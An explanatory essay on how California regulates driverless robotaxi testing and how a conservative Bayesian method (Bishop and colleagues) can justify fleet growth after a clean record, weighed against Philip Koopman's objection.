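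The rules are stricter about new places than about new software. A company must apply to change its driverless testing permit if it wants to use a different type of road or a new area, operate at different hours, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or add a new vehicle model. A software update alone does not require an application, although it could change how the car behaves on every street it already uses. Exempting updates is reasonable, because requiring 25,000 supervised miles for every release might slow down safety fixes, but it leaves the department dependent on later reports to find out about faulty updates.

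Once a company is testing without drivers, it must send the state its federal crash reports and monthly reports on immobilised cars. The last draft released for public comment, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), would also require monthly mileage, reported separately for testing with and without a driver. Companies would have to report how long an immobilised car was stopped, what they did to move it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Separate mileage would solve part of the problem researchers had when they tried to compare Cruise's and Waymo's crash rates with and without safety drivers.

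The California DMV can also reverse a step. If testing becomes dangerous, the agency may reduce the fleet, bar it from certain areas or road types, or require a test driver again under certain conditions. To get the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

Other places distinguish supervised from driverless operation differently. Beijing's pilot zone for connected vehicles also issued a permit specifically for driverless operation, to Pony.ai in January 2023, according to *Pony.ai receives permit to deploy fully driverless L4 autonomous vehicles in Beijing* (Brook-Jones, 2023). In the United States, the rules vary by state, so whether a Tesla robotaxi's miles in September 2026 were supervised or driverless depended partly on how good the software was and partly on whether the car was in California or in Texas or Florida.

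### How a clean record can justify a larger fleet

After the first driverless trips, a company has to decide how quickly to add cars. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much more driving a clean record can justify. Their method limits the chance of a mishap over a stated amount of future driving, which takes far fewer miles than proving that the cars are safer than human drivers.

The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so the assessor states only one belief and assumes the worst about everything else. In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability that the car has no dangerous design faults. A robotaxi with no such faults is implausible, so for the early stages the assessor can instead state a probability that mishaps are rare enough to ignore over the planned test.

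In one example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessor is 80% confident that the cars will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. They describe this rate as near the average for human drivers, so an accident here means roughly a fatal one. The company will accept a 10% chance of an accident in each stage of the test, and each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

The company starts with one car. If the car completes its first month without a mishap, the method allows three times as much driving in the next stage, enough for three cars for a month.

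| Month | Cars | Vehicle-months driven so far | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

In the third month, the company could have used 12 cars but chose nine. If it then keeps the fleet at nine, the 39 vehicle-months last a little over four months.

The factor of three comes from working out which bad car would be most likely to pass the first month and then have a mishap in the next stage. The assessor has allowed a 20% chance that the cars are worse than the stated limit, without saying how much worse. A terrible car would probably have had a mishap in the first month, and one only slightly over the limit would probably get through the next stage too. The worst case is in between, at about one mishap every 20,000 kilometres. That car has a 61% chance of a clean first month, but only a 22% chance of getting through the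 next three vehicle-months.

After a clean first month, the probability that the car is this bad falls from 20% to 13%. A car this bad has a 78% chance of a mishap in the next stage. Multiplying 13% by 78% gives about 10%, the limit the company set.

The same calculation works after 13 vehicle-months, except that the bad car that is hardest to detect now has one mishap every 260,000 kilometres. The prior confidence an assessor needs depends on the ratio of future driving to past driving. The next table gives this confidence for different ratios, using values Bishop and colleagues calculated.

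| Next stage compared with all driving so far | To be 90% sure of no mishap | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times as much | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times as much | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record can supply much of an assessor's confidence in the next stage if that stage is short compared with the record. An assessor who was only 50% confident before the test can be 95% sure of getting through a stage one fifth as long as the record. If the next stage is far longer than the record, the assessor must have had almost all of that confidence before the test.

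In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's cars drove about seven times as far without a driver as in all their earlier driverless operation. To put the chance of a given kind of mishap in that quarter at no more than 10%, an assessor would have needed to be about 85% confident in the cars before they first drove without a driver. The earlier driverless miles would also have had to be free of that kind of mishap.

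A growing fleet also uses up its allowance of future miles faster. If a company adds cars at a steady rate, its total mileage grows with the square of time. If *k* is the permitted ratio of future to past miles, the record then covers a future period of √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the time since the fleet began to grow. When *k* is 3, one clean year supports one more year of driving, compared with three more for a fleet of constant size.

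Sudden fleet growth has a larger effect. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a vehicle for a restricted site such as a mine, with *k* at 5. Two years without a mishap in a fleet of five vehicles would justify running the same number for another ten years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the same record covers only the next ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the period from falling below about 15 months. A company can use the method to choose a growth rate that leaves it time to react to what it learns.

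The 80% example works only for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, because after that even the permitted accident rate adds noticeably to the risk. Like Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the method also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same.

A single mishap also removes all the confidence that the simplest version of the method provides, because it proves the car was not free of faults. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a good car should almost never have a serious accident. A large fleet will eventually have one even if its cars are very safe, so by then the company needs a different method.

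### Koopman's objection

The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to using driverless testing to establish that a car is safe. A company that needs this testing doesn't yet know whether its car is safe, so it is exposing the public to a risk that nobody has shown to be acceptable. Koopman argues that growing the fleet in steps does not solve this problem.

The example supports much of this objection. The 10% limit applies only from the second month. In the first month, the company has no driverless record, so the chance of a mishap could be as high as 20%, which is the assessor's initial doubt. Judged from the first day, the chance of at least one mishap in the first 100 vehicle-months could be about 21%, and starting with one car and growing in steps, rather than starting with fifty, doesn't lower it.

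Three clean months don't rule out that the cars are very dangerous either. By the calculation, there is still a 13% chance that the cars would have a fatal accident every 260,000 kilometres, more than 500 times as often as American drivers. Few engineers would think that likely, but the company would need other evidence to rule it out.

Growing the fleet gradually can limit how many people are hurt before the company stops. Suppose the software causes a serious crash every 100,000 kilometres, and the company takes a week after the first crash to find the cause and ground the fleet. Three cars would probably have no further crash in that week, while a thousand cars would have about 23. This is a very good reason to start small, although a pedestrian who crosses in front of one of the cars is in the same danger whatever the fleet's size.

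Bishop and colleagues cite Koopman's work in favour of monitoring safety throughout a car's life and using what happens on the road to improve it. But the disagreement is about whether a developer can have well-founded confidence in the car before its first driverless mile. Bishop and colleagues assume that it can, arguing that nobody would begin even a small test without such confidence. They treat how much confidence the earlier evidence should give as a separate problem.

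People can be confident enough to start and still be wrong. Bishop and colleagues themselves mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control system was certain to destroy it. Both were expensive systems that their developers had checked carefully. If a robotaxi company's 80% confidence is equally unfounded, the calculation based on it gives no real protection.

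But if the confidence is justified, Koopman's objection is much weaker. The first driverless miles would confirm what the company had already concluded from other evidence, and gradual growth would limit the harm if that conclusion was wrong. Earlier testing can't entirely rule out that possibility, so requiring certainty would keep safety drivers in the cars forever, even when the software alone would hurt fewer people than human drivers do.

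Outside reviewers should therefore look most closely at the evidence from before the first driverless mile. California requires some of that scrutiny too late. A company must give the state data from its supervised testing before it removes the driver, but it does not have to submit a safety case until it applies for deployment, after at least 50,000 driverless miles on public roads.
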